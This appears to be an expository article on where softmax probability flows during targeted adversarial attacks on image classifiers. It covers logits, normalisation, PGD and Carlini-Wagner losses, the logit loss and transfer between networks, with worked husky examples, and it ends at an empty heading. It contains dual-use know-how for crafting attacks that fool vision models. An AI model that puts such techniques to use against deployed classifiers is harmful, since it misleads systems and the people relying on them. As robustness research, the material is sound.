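# Where probability goes during targeted adversarial attacks on softmax image classifiers

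## Softmax classifiers and targeted attacks

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label, or class, from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks that end in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw scores into one probability per class. These probabilities always sum to one. In an adversarial attack, an attacker slightly alters a picture's pixels so that the network predicts a wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks that class in advance.

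A successful targeted attack lowers the probability of the original class. Because the probabilities sum to one, the other classes together gain what it loses, and the target class ends up with most of it. The effect on the remaining classes, both during the attack and at the end, is less obvious. A natural guess is that an attack on a picture of a dog first moves probability to other breeds of dog. Testing this takes care because the softmax, the attack and the network can each affect how probability moves between classes.

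### From pixels to probabilities

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four classifiers that accept images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a photograph of a Siberian husky enters such a network as 150,528 numbers.

The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. In the simple design that *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses for its notation, a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds some constants and applies a non-linear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The input to the final layer is a list h of the image's features, usually several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Training sets the weights, so nobody decides in advance what a given feature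 responds to. The final layer uses the same features for every class.

The final layer holds one row of weights for each class j, its class vector w_j. The product of that vector with the features, plus a constant b_j, is the raw score of the class, or logit:

z_j = w_j · h + b_j

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax converts the logits into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

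The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which is also the one with the highest logit. Here is the husky with invented logits and a list cut down to four classes:

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian husky | 5 | 148.4 | 0.664 | 0.41 |
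| Malamute | 4 | 54.6 | 0.244 | 1.41 |
| Eskimo dog | 3 | 20.1 | 0.090 | 2.41 |
| Container ship | −1 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 6.41 |

The source class, s, is the network's prediction for the clean image, which in this example is Siberian husky. The runner-up is the class with the second highest probability, malamute. The target class, t, is the class the attacker wants the network to predict, such as container ship. Third classes are all the classes other than the source and target, including malamute and Eskimo dog.

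The last column shows the cross-entropy loss for each class, which measures how badly the prediction misses that class. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the general formula for cross-entropy as −Σ_i u_i log v_i, where v is the list of predicted probabilities and u the list of desired ones. When u puts all the probability on a single class y, the formula reduces to −log p_y, where p_y is the predicted probability of y. This loss is zero when p_y is one and grows without bound as p_y approaches zero.

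Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss on average over many labelled pictures, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels. To get the husky classified as a container ship, the attacker has to lower the loss from 6.41 to nearly zero. The loss −log p_t includes only the target's probability, but that probability depends on every logit through the sum in the softmax.

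### The size limit and the choice of target

An attacker who could change the image without limit could easily make the network predict container ship, so the change, called the perturbation, has to stay small. Carlini and Wagner describe three common measures of its size. L0 is the number of altered pixels. L2 is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, and researchers usually write the limit on it as ε.

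*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 networks trained to resist attack, 166 of them under an L∞ limit. The usual limits are 8/255 for small CIFAR images and 4/255 for the larger ImageNet ones. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the ImageNet limit lets the attacker raise or lower each of the husky's 150,528 values by at most 4. For the other 20 networks, the limit is an L2 distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, or about 2.3 per colour value if the attacker spreads the change evenly. Carlini and Wagner concede that neither measure matches human perception exactly.

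An untargeted attack succeeds when the network predicts any class other than the source class. A targeted attack is harder because the network has to predict a particular class, t. Researchers choose t in different ways. Carlini and Wagner use three conventions: a wrong class drawn at random, the easiest of many wrong classes they attack, and the hardest. Liu and colleagues picked a target by hand for each of 100 images, choosing one far in meaning from the true class. The choice strongly affects where probability can go, because an attack from husky to malamute can keep it within the dog classes, while an attack from husky to container ship has to move it outside them.

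### Projected gradient descent and the Carlini-Wagner attack

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for it as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. Their formula is untargeted and climbs: it raises the loss of the correct class. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, use the version that descends toward a chosen class. In the notation used here it reads:

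x^(n+1) = Π( x^(n) − α · sign(∇J(x^(n), t)) )

Here x^(n) is the current image, x^(n+1) is the next one, and J is the cross-entropy loss for the target class t. The gradient ∇J contains one number per colour value, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. The sign function reduces each number to plus or minus one, so every colour value changes by the same amount, the step size α, however much it affects the loss. The minus sign moves the image against the gradient, which lowers the loss and raises p_t if the step is small enough. The projection Π then takes any colour value that differs from the original photograph by more than ε and sets it back to that limit. The attacker computes a new gradient at the resulting image and repeats the process.

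On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against attacks that took seven steps of size 2 and could change each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Seven steps could otherwise change a value by 14, so the projection is needed to enforce the limit. Mądry and colleagues started each attack from a random point within the limit, whereas Ozbulak and colleagues started from the clean image, took 50 steps and allowed a much larger ε of 38/255.

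Each attack run produces a series of images. Those that are already perturbed but have not yet reached the target are called intermediate adversarial examples, and the network assigns each of them a probability for every class. Carlini and Wagner studied images along the straight line between a clean image and the finished adversarial one, using the first 1,000 test images of two small datasets. The target's logit rose almost linearly along the line (the correlation was above 0.9), and they concluded that its probability follows an S-shaped curve, flat at first and then steep. PGD does not move in a straight line, so the finding applies to it only loosely. The finding also doesn't cover how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

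The L2 form of the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack minimises the squared size of the perturbation plus a constant c times max(max_{j≠t} z_j − z_t, −κ), where max_{j≠t} z_j − z_t is the highest non-target logit minus the target's logit. It sets no fixed limit on the perturbation's size. The term multiplied by c stops falling once the target's logit leads all others by κ, and the attack searches for the smallest c at which it still succeeds.

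These attacks have been known for years, but no defence fully stops them. The best defence on CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's comparison classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. The four ImageNet networks of Reznik and colleagues, all trained on attacked images to resist them, classify 71% to 80% of clean images correctly and 42% to 62% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

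### White-box attacks and transfer

PGD needs the gradient, which can't be computed without access to the network's weights. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one in which the attacker has little or none. An attacker without the weights can still make the adversarial image on a network of their own and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the network they want to attack. The first network is called the surrogate and the second the victim (*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, 2026). A typical current test, in *Season* (2026), uses 5,000 ImageNet pictures, ten attack steps on a single surrogate, a generous perturbation limit of 16/255, and eight victims of varied design.

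Ozbulak and colleagues distinguish two ways a targeted image can transfer. When the surrogate predicts t, the transfer is targeted if the victim also predicts t and untargeted if the victim predicts a wrong class other than t.

Targeted attacks transfer between networks far less often than untargeted ones. In experiments by Liu and colleagues (2016), untargeted attacks on one ImageNet network reduced the accuracy of four others to between 5% and 39% on images they had all classified correctly. Targeted images made on one network received the target label from another only 0% to 4% of the time. Attacking four networks at once raised that to between 11% and 46% on a fifth. Targeted transfer from a single network remains hard. In *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025), the strongest method reached its target in about 85% of attempts on the attacked network and in at most 1.4% on five other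 undefended ones.

When a targeted image misleads the victim network but misses its target, the victim has put it in a third class, neither the true class nor the target. Researchers can count how often each third class occurs, but these counts reflect the behavior of two networks, so they don't directly show where the attacked network's own probability went.

### CIFAR-10, ImageNet and WordNet

CIFAR-10 is the small dataset. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 values each), divided evenly among ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Any targeted attack therefore leaves only eight classes besides the source and the target. Some source classes have an obvious relative, such as truck for automobile, but others, such as frog, hardly have one.

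ImageNet is far larger, and attack research nearly always uses the 1,000-class subset from its annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images for the version in use since 2012. The classes come from WordNet, an English database that arranges sets of synonyms in a hierarchy, so that a husky is a dog and a dog is an animal. No class in the competition is an ancestor of another in this hierarchy.

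The selection of classes is weighted towards dogs. For 2012 the organisers replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test fine distinctions. Russakovsky and colleagues count 120 breeds, while *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives 118, excluding wolves, foxes and wild dogs. The class list in *IIRC* (2020) has separate entries for Siberian husky, malamute and Eskimo dog. Ozbulak and colleagues, who sort the classes into WordNet groups, find 130 canines and 13 felines. If images were misclassified at random, a husky would therefore be labelled as another canine about 13% of the time, and a cat as another feline about 1% of the time. To show that attacks favour related classes, a study has to find rates higher than these.

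WordNet also groups things by meaning rather than appearance. *BREEDS* (2020) gives the example of umbrella and roof, which are both coverings but look nothing alike. Semantic similarity here means closeness in a hierarchy such as WordNet, while visual similarity means closeness within the network, for example the cosine of the angle between two class vectors. The two often coincide, but the hierarchy itself cannot be the reason. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) notes that the classifiers it examined did not use the hierarchy in training. Husky and malamute were simply separate labels, so any similarity the classifiers learned between them had to come from the images.

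Human impressions are a poor guide to visual similarity in this sense. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of their robust networks disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices about half the time, which is chance, on the images it was used to generate. Those images were designed to expose disagreement, so this is a harsh test. But 17 other robust networks that weren't used to generate the images agreed with people only 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

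### Three ways a third class can gain

Suppose that partway through the attack on the husky image, the probability of malamute has risen from 0.24 to 0.42. Lowering the husky logit from 5 to 4 would be enough to produce that rise, even with every other logit unchanged, because softmax probabilities must sum to 1. So one question is how much third classes gain from normalisation alone.

The attack may also change the malamute logit. Cross-entropy and the CW margin reward different changes to the logits. Which third classes each loss raises or lowers, and by how much, is a separate question.

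The attacker also cannot set logits one at a time. They can change only the pixels, and this changes features that all the classes share. The remaining question is how malamute is affected when a perturbation aimed at husky and container ship alters features that malamute also depends on.

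## What normalisation does by itself

Normalisation is the division step in the softmax. When an attack shrinks the exponential for the husky class, the sum in the denominator shrinks too, so every other class gets a larger share of the probability. The formula determines the size of each gain, whatever the network or the attack.

### The odds between two classes

For any two classes i and j, the softmax divides exp(z_i) and exp(z_j) by the same sum. Dividing one probability by the other cancels that sum:

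p_i / p_j = exp(z_i − z_j)

This ratio is the odds of class i against class j, and it depends only on the logits of those two classes. If a network gives husky 11 times the probability of malamute, an attack can change the ratio only by changing the gap between the husky and malamute logits. Changing the other 998 logits of an ImageNet classifier can raise or lower both probabilities, but always by the same factor.

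The property is older than neural image classifiers. Train (2009), in *Logit*, traces the softmax formula to Duncan Luce, who derived it in 1959 as a model of how people choose between options. Luce assumed that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, restate his theorem that, if every option has a nonzero probability, this assumption holds exactly when the probabilities have the softmax form. An image classifier's list of classes is fixed, but lowering a class's logit without limit has the same effect as deleting the class.

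### When a class gains

Suppose an attack changes each logit z_j by an amount d_j, which may be positive, negative or zero. The new probability of class j is

p_j(new) = p_j exp(d_j) / Σ_k p_k exp(d_k)

The sum in the denominator is an average of the factors exp(d_k), weighted by the old probabilities. Class j gains only if its own factor is larger than that average. Taking natural logarithms gives the gain condition:

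d_j > log Σ_k p_k exp(d_k)

A class's fate therefore depends on how its logit moves compared with the others, and classes that already have a lot of probability count most in the comparison. If every logit rises by 5, the threshold is also 5 and no probability changes. *Can a Learner Regret Using a No-Regret Algorithm?* (2026) lists this among the standard properties of the softmax, along with its matrix of derivatives. For a very small change in one logit z_k, the derivatives are

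∂p_k/∂z_k = p_k (1 − p_k)

∂p_j/∂z_k = −p_j p_k, for every other class j

The other classes' probabilities add up to 1 − p_k, so their derivatives add up to −p_k (1 − p_k). This exactly cancels the change in class k, so the other classes together lose whatever class k gains. Each loses in proportion to its current probability, p_j.

When all the logits change slightly, p_j changes by approximately p_j times the difference between d_j, the change in class j's logit, and the probability-weighted average of all the logit changes. So for small steps, a class gains probability if its logit change is greater than that average.

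Softmax also limits how fast probability can move as the logits change. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the change in the probabilities is at most half the change in the logits, measured in L2, L∞ or any other Lp norm. Gao and Pavel (2017) had proved a bound twice as large for L2 in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory*. The probabilities usually move much less than the limit allows, because the derivative of p_k with respect to its own logit, p_k (1 − p_k), is largest when p_k is one half and close to zero when p_k is near zero or one.

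### One husky, two attacks

The table uses invented probabilities for a photograph of a husky and four classes. It shows the effect of raising only the school bus logit and, separately, of lowering only the husky logit.

| Class | Clean image | Bus logit raised by 9.2 | Husky logit lowered by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siberian husky | 0.9000 | 0.452 | 0.309 |
| Malamute | 0.0800 | 0.040 | 0.552 |
| Wolf | 0.0199 | 0.010 | 0.137 |
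| School bus | 0.0001 | 0.497 | 0.0007 |

Raising the bus logit by 9.2 multiplies the bus's exponential by about 9,900, which makes the sum of the exponentials 1.99 times as large. The husky, malamute and wolf logits don't change, but their probabilities are all divided by 1.99, so each class loses about half its probability. Husky is still 11.25 times as likely as malamute, and malamute is still about four times as likely as wolf.

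The bus's probability rises very unevenly. The first 4.6 of the 9.2 brings it to just under 1%, and the other 4.6 brings it to almost 50%. This is the S-shaped curve that Carlini and Wagner described for the target class. It comes from the softmax, because when a class's probability is 0.0001, changing its logit barely changes that probability.

Lowering the husky logit by 3 shrinks the softmax denominator to 0.145 of its old value, so the other three probabilities each grow by a factor of 6.9. The malamute becomes the predicted class, even though its logit is again unchanged. The husky probability falls by 0.591, of which 80% goes to the malamute, 19.9% to the wolf and 0.1% to the bus. On the clean image, the 0.1 not assigned to the husky was split among them in the same proportions.

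Lowering the husky logit barely helps an attacker who wants the image classified as a school bus. However far that logit falls, the probability of school bus cannot exceed 0.001, because malamute stays 800 times as likely. To overtake malamute, the bus logit has to rise by about 6.7 relative to the malamute logit.

A class can gain probability while its logit falls. If the husky logit drops by 3 and the malamute logit by 1, the gain threshold is about −2.4, so the malamute's probability rises from 0.08 to 0.31. A class can also lose probability while its logit rises. If the bus logit rises by 9.2 and the malamute logit by 0.5, the malamute's probability falls from 0.08 to 0.065.

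An attack can also make both changes in the table. Suppose that halfway through, it has lowered the husky logit by 3 and raised the bus logit by 6. The malamute now has the highest probability at 0.43, ahead of the husky at 0.24, the bus at 0.22 and the wolf at 0.11. Raising the bus logit by another 3.2 brings the bus to 0.87 and the malamute back down to 0.07. The predicted label has gone from husky to malamute to school bus, which looks like a detour through a related category, even though the malamute logit never changed. A dog label halfway through an attack therefore does not by itself show that the attack pushes the image towards other dogs.

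### Proportional sharing and meaning

In these examples, the probability that husky loses goes to the other classes in proportion to what each already had. The names of the classes don't affect the calculation. If the 0.08 had belonged to dogsled instead of malamute, dogsled would have risen to 0.552 and become the prediction.

A related class can still gain the most probability, since a network that poorly separates huskies from malamutes will often rank malamute second on a husky photograph. In that case the resemblance has already affected the clean image's probabilities, and normalisation only scales up those of the classes other than husky.

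Researchers who model human choices regard proportional sharing as a weakness. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives the example of guessing someone's favourite pet. If the options are "dog" and "cat", each has a probability of one half. Adding "feline" with the same score gives each option one third, taking equally from "dog" and "cat". A sensible model would keep "dog" at one half and split the other half between the two words for cats. *Counterfactual Inference for Consumer Choice Across Many Product Categories* (2019) calls this pattern proportional substitution and considers the underlying assumption clearly inappropriate in many cases.

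The same problem arises with travel choices. *Estimation of Rational Inattention--Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) compares several models on simulated travellers after a cut in train travel times. In the simulation, the faster train shifted the logarithm of each traveller's car-to-air odds by 0.07 on average. The two standard logit models, which use the softmax formula, predicted no change in those odds.

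Image classifiers are less restricted than this, because the network computes new logits for every image. The attack's loss or the features that classes share can raise the logits for dogs relative to those for vehicles, and the softmax then raises the probabilities for dogs relative to those for vehicles.

Odds invariance lets researchers separate such a preference from the effect of normalisation. On the clean husky image, malamute is 4.02 times as likely as wolf. Suppose that halfway through an attack it is 10 times as likely. Normalisation cannot change this ratio, so the gap between the two logits must have widened by log(10/4.02), or about 0.9.

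If the odds are still 4.02, the two logits have moved by the same amount. That amount could be zero, or both could have risen, for instance because the attack strengthened a feature that malamutes and wolves share. So the comparison should also include unrelated third classes. If the odds among all the third classes stay the same, normalisation is enough to explain the relative sizes of their gains in probability.

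### Weak-looking images with high logits

Probabilities contain slightly less information than logits. In exact arithmetic, they determine the difference between any two logits but not the overall level, since adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) showed how much this can matter when researchers judge an adversarial image by its confidence, meaning the probability of the predicted class.

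In one experiment they raised the logits of two classes together, giving the larger push to whichever was behind. Once those two logits are far above all the rest, the confidence depends only on the gap between them:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap))

A gap of 0.4 between the top two logits gives a confidence of about 0.6, whether the logits are 20 and 19.6 or 200 and 199.6. An attacked image with this gap looks weak when strength is measured by confidence, even though the attack may have changed its logits a lot.

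Ozbulak and colleagues made such images on VGG-16 and tested them on another network, ResNet-50. The average confidence on VGG-16 stayed near 0.6 while more and more of the images transferred. They had removed the images that never transferred within 500 steps, so the transfer rate was bound to end at 100%, but that doesn't affect the main finding that confidence stayed flat as transfer improved.

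They also state a general rule that, by the gain condition, does not always hold: raising the top class's logit does not raise that class's probability if the logit of any other class with a nonzero probability rises by more. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, raising the first logit by 1 and the second by 1.1 takes the first class from 0.5 to 0.66, because the first two classes both gain at the third's expense. The rule holds when the remaining classes have almost no probability to lose, as in their two-class images.

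### What rounding hides

The other experiment in the 2018 paper raised the logit of a single class as far as possible. Ozbulak and colleagues took a photograph that ResNet-50 labelled as an arctic fox with a confidence of 0.99 and turned it into three adversarial images, all of which the network labelled as a radio with a confidence of 1. The radio logits for these images were roughly 100, 500 and 4,000. Among genuine images in the ImageNet validation set, the highest logit for any class was about 52, and the highest for the radio class was about 23.

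These cases are extreme because the attack followed the gradient of the radio logit directly and could change the image by any amount, as long as the result was a valid image. More ordinary attacks show the same pattern. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, made 1,000 adversarial images using 100 steps of a PGD-like attack and of the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack. Confidence jumped to 100% within the first few steps, while the top logit kept rising. They suggest flagging any image whose top logit is higher than genuine images of that class ever produce, though they concede that an attacker who knows the threshold can keep the logit below it.

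In exact arithmetic the three radio images would have slightly different confidences, all just below 1. Computers store numbers with limited precision, however, and round such values to exactly 1. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, work out where this happens. They define the margin m as the top logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the other classes' exponentials, so that the top probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). When exp(−m) is too small to register next to 1, the computer drops it:

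| Number format | Margin at which the top probability becomes exactly 1 |
|---|---|
| 16-bit (bfloat16) | about 5.5 |
| 32-bit | about 16.6 |
| 64-bit | about 36.7 |

The clean husky has a margin of only 2.2. Multiplying all its logits by 10 would leave husky as the prediction but push the margin above 24, and a 32-bit program would then round the probability to exactly 1. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) found that long training can have this effect too. After a network has fitted all its training examples, further training mostly scales up its logits, until rounding errors stop it from learning.

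Rounding affects the third classes much less. In their proof, Ozbulak and colleagues assume a single smallest step between numbers, so all the other probabilities become zero as soon as the top one becomes 1. Real floating-point numbers are spaced much more closely near zero than near 1. A 32-bit number can be as small as about 10^−38, according to Barron and colleagues, so the other probabilities stay above zero until the margin reaches about 88. Up to that point, a researcher can still calculate the odds between malamute and wolf on an image that the network classifies as a school bus with a confidence of 1, if the program saves the small probabilities in full. Saving the logits is safer because it avoids the problem.

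Rounding can also upset the balance between gains and losses. Barron and colleagues give an example with three classes whose logits are 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is correct. The derivatives of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits should add up to zero. In standard 32-bit code, the first derivative comes out as zero, while the other two stay slightly positive (about 0.000000015 each). They fix this by avoiding adding a tiny number to 1 and calculating the first derivative as minus the sum of the others.

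Errors like these can spoil the gradient that an attack follows. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports 100-step PGD attacks on a range of defended networks. One CIFAR-10 defence, neural level sets, kept 79.12% accuracy when the attack used ordinary cross-entropy. When the attack first divided the logits by the gap between the top two, accuracy fell to 40.15%, close to the 39.77% under AutoAttack. This defence was an outlier, since rescaling changed accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points for the other CIFAR-10 networks in the same L∞ test. The paper attributes the improvement to smaller rounding errors. That may not be the whole explanation, because rescaling the logits also changes how much weight the loss puts on each of the other classes.

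## How the attack's loss moves the other classes

Normalisation turns changes in the logits into changes in probability, but it doesn't determine which logits change. In a gradient attack, that depends partly on the loss. PGD follows the gradient of the loss J with respect to the pixels x, and the chain rule splits this gradient into one term per class:

∇_x J = Σ_j (∂J/∂z_j) ∇_x z_j

The factor ∂J/∂z_j is the rate at which the loss changes with the logit of class j. It depends only on the loss function and the current logits. The factor ∇_x z_j is the rate at which that logit changes with each pixel, and it depends on the network.

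To isolate the effect of the loss, suppose an attacker could move each logit directly, without going through the pixels, by η times its derivative, where η is a step size. This is an idealisation, since changing pixels moves many logits at once, but it gives a baseline. Anything a real attack does differently must come from the network or from details such as PGD's sign function. The free-logit results below are derived from the softmax formula, not taken from published findings.

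### Untargeted cross-entropy

An untargeted attack raises −log p_s, the cross-entropy loss for the source class. Each step lowers the source's logit by η(1 − p_s) and raises every other logit by η p_j, in proportion to that class's current probability.

On the husky photograph from the school bus example, where husky starts at a probability of 0.9, the first step raises the malamute logit four times as much as the wolf logit and 800 times as much as the bus logit. As malamute's probability grows, its logit rises faster. With η = 1, malamute overtakes husky on the seventh step, with a probability of 0.52 to husky's 0.43. By then the ratio of malamute's probability to wolf's has grown from 4 to about 11, whereas normalisation alone would have left it at 4.

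The runner-up has an advantage in the real pixel gradient too. Yu and colleagues rewrite that gradient as a weighted sum, with one term for each gap between neighbouring classes in the ranking. Until the attack succeeds, the gap between the source and the runner-up has the largest weight, 1 − p_s. In the husky example, that weight is 0.1, compared with 0.02 for the gap between malamute and wolf.

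Researchers who train language models call the same mathematics the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of one answer, the other answers gain in proportion to the probability they already have, according to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025). *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic. The effect isn't specific to language, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) credits Ren and Sutherland with showing it in multiclass logistic regression. The derivatives with respect to the logits are the same whether training changes the weights or an attack changes the pixels.

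### Targeted cross-entropy

A targeted attack lowers −log p_t, where p_t is the target class's probability. Each step raises the target's logit by η(1 − p_t) and lowers every other logit by η times that class's own probability. The logits of all classes other than the original and the target therefore fall, but their probabilities can still rise.

In the gain condition for small steps, the average logit change is now η(p_t − Σ_k p_k²), while the logit of a third class r changes by −η p_r. So r gains as long as

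p_r + p_t < Σ_k p_k²

The sum of squares is large when one class dominates. On the clean husky image it is 0.8168, while p_r + p_t is 0.0801 for malamute and 0.02 for wolf, so both classes gain probability. In a very small first step, 79% of the probability that husky loses goes to malamute, 21% to wolf and 0.2% to the bus. Lowering the husky logit alone gave almost the same split, so nearly all of the third classes' gain at this stage comes from normalisation.

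The table follows the attack further, with η = 1:

| Step | Siberian husky | Malamute | Wolf | School bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.254 | 0.076 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.464 | 0.338 | 0.147 | 0.051 |
| 6 | 0.255 | 0.224 | 0.137 | 0.384 |
| 8 | 0.112 | 0.103 | 0.072 | 0.714 |

Malamute's probability more than quadruples before it stops rising after step 4, when p_r + p_t (0.389) exceeds the sum of squares (0.353). Wolf's probability rises for one more step because it is lower than malamute's.

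The odds of malamute against wolf fall from 4.0 to 2.3 by step 4, because the attack lowers the likelier class's logit more. Untargeted cross-entropy raises these odds. If they rise during a real targeted attack with cross-entropy, neither normalisation nor the loss's direct effect on the logits can explain it.

Malamute gets close to husky in the table but never passes it. Each step shrinks the gap between their logits by η(p_s − p_r), and p_s − p_r is always less than half of that gap, so no step with η up to 2 can close it. The earlier example in which malamute briefly took first place therefore cannot arise this way. When a third class leads partway through a targeted cross-entropy attack, the cause must lie outside the idealisation, such as very large steps or pixels that move several logits together.

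### Losses that act on fewer logits

The targeted Carlini-Wagner margin involves only two logits at a time. It raises the target's logit and lowers the strongest rival's by the same amount. On the husky image with free logits, the attack first lowers husky and leaves malamute alone. Once the bus logit has risen by 2.4 and the husky logit has fallen by 2.4, husky and malamute each have a probability of 0.44, while bus is still at 0.006. The attack then lowers husky and malamute in turn. Malamute can become the top class, but its logit leads by less than one step's change.

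In an untargeted attack, the margin loss compares the source class with whichever wrong class is currently strongest, while cross-entropy depends only on the source's probability, regardless of which class gains. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) compared the two losses using Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. Against a ResNet-50, with a limit of 15,000 iterations, the attack succeeded on 98.7% of images with the margin loss and 85.0% with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy reached 98.0% when the attack fixed the leading wrong class as its target partway through, which suggests that much of the margin loss's advantage came from concentrating on one wrong class.

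The difference between the losses is usually smaller when the attack uses gradients. In Yu and colleagues' untargeted PGD tests, the margin loss was stronger than cross-entropy on 12 of 15 defended CIFAR-10 networks, but by less than 3 percentage points on 11 of those 12.

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, removed the softmax from the loss. Their logit loss is −z_t, so its derivative is −1 for the target's logit and zero for every other logit. If the logits could move independently, only the bus logit would rise and every other class would lose probability, as in the earlier case. Under this loss, any gain by a third class has to come from connections between the logits inside the network.

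Another group of losses pushes chosen rival classes down. In *Enhancing Targeted Transferability via Suppressing High-Confidence Labels*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues address a problem with transferring attacks between networks. They attacked a photograph of a bulbul, a songbird, so that ResNet-50 would label it a church. The bulbul's probability fell from 0.96 to 0.0 on that network, but it was still 0.87 on a second network, Inception-v3. They call this the restoring effect. One possible reason, based on the derivatives, is that cross-entropy lowers the source class's logit in proportion to that class's probability, so it stops pushing once the probability is near zero, even if the logit is only just low enough to make it so.

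Zeng and colleagues use the loss −(z_t − 0.2 z_s), where z_t and z_s are the target and source logits. This loss keeps pushing the source logit down at a constant rate. After three quarters of the steps, the attack also begins lowering the logits of ten other high-confidence labels. These labels often resemble the target. When the target is bulbul, they may include other birds, such as jay and jacamar, and lowering their logits could also lower the bulbul's. The attack therefore uses only the part of the gradient for lowering these labels that is perpendicular to the gradient of the original loss.

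The direct effect of each loss on the logits, per unit of step size, is:

| Loss | Target | Source | Third class r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted cross-entropy | no target | down by 1 − p_s | up by p_r |
| Targeted cross-entropy | up by 1 − p_t | down by p_s | down by p_r |
| Targeted CW margin | up by 1 | down by 1 if strongest rival | down by 1 if strongest rival |
| Logit loss | up by 1 | none | none |
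| Loss of Zeng and colleagues | up by 1 | down by 0.2 | none at first, later down for ten labels |

Researchers disagree about whether lowering rival classes helps an attack transfer. Zhao and colleagues found that the CW margin transferred consistently worse than the logit loss. They suggest that suppressing other classes is unnecessary and may limit how far the target's logit rises. Zeng and colleagues suppressed other classes and still improved on the logit loss in most of their tests. For transfer from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, for example, the success rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1%. The two results are compatible if the strongest rivals late in an attack share features with the target. The CW margin pushes such a rival down at full strength, whereas the method of Zeng and colleagues removes the part of that push that would also lower the target's logit.

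### Why the cross-entropy gradient fades

The logits are products of the features h and the class vectors, so the effect of the loss can also be written in terms of features. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, derive the direction in which targeted cross-entropy moves h:

−∂J/∂h = Σ_i p_i (w_t − w_i)

Each term moves the features towards the target's class vector and away from class i's, weighted by the probability of i. At the start of the husky attack, the husky term has a weight of 0.9. The target's term is zero, so the remaining weights add up to 1 − p_t, and the sum shrinks as p_t approaches 1.

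The other classes' probability shrinks quickly as the target's logit lead grows. With only two classes, a target that leads by 6 has a probability of 0.9975, and at a lead of 20 the other class has a probability of about two billionths. Weng and colleagues averaged the logits of 50 images during attacks on ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the target's lead over the other classes grew rapidly in the first few steps and then levelled off, whereas it kept growing under the logit loss.

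Transfer rates follow the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues made targeted images on ResNet-50 and tested them on DenseNet-121 after 20, 100 and 300 steps:

| Loss | 20 steps | 100 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Logit loss | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

The two losses look almost equal after 20 steps, which used to be the usual number. Targeted attacks are now run for longer to allow for the slower growth. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* uses 300 steps for targeted attacks and 10 for untargeted ones.

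A small gradient isn't a complete explanation, though, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. A gradient a thousand times smaller produces the same step. Size matters more in attacks with momentum, which add each new gradient to a running total of earlier ones. The formula Zeng and colleagues give adds each gradient at its original size, so large early gradients can outweigh small later ones. The formula in Zhao and colleagues' paper rescales every gradient before adding it, which removes this effect.

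The two losses also push the features in different directions, and taking the sign of the gradient does not remove this difference. Dividing the cross-entropy formula by 1 − p_t leaves the target's vector minus a weighted average of the other classes' vectors. Late in an attack, the few highest-scoring of these classes dominate the average. The logit loss always moves the features along w_t alone. Cross-entropy therefore uses part of a limited perturbation to separate the target from classes that the target already outscores on the attacked network.

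### Temperature and logit calibration

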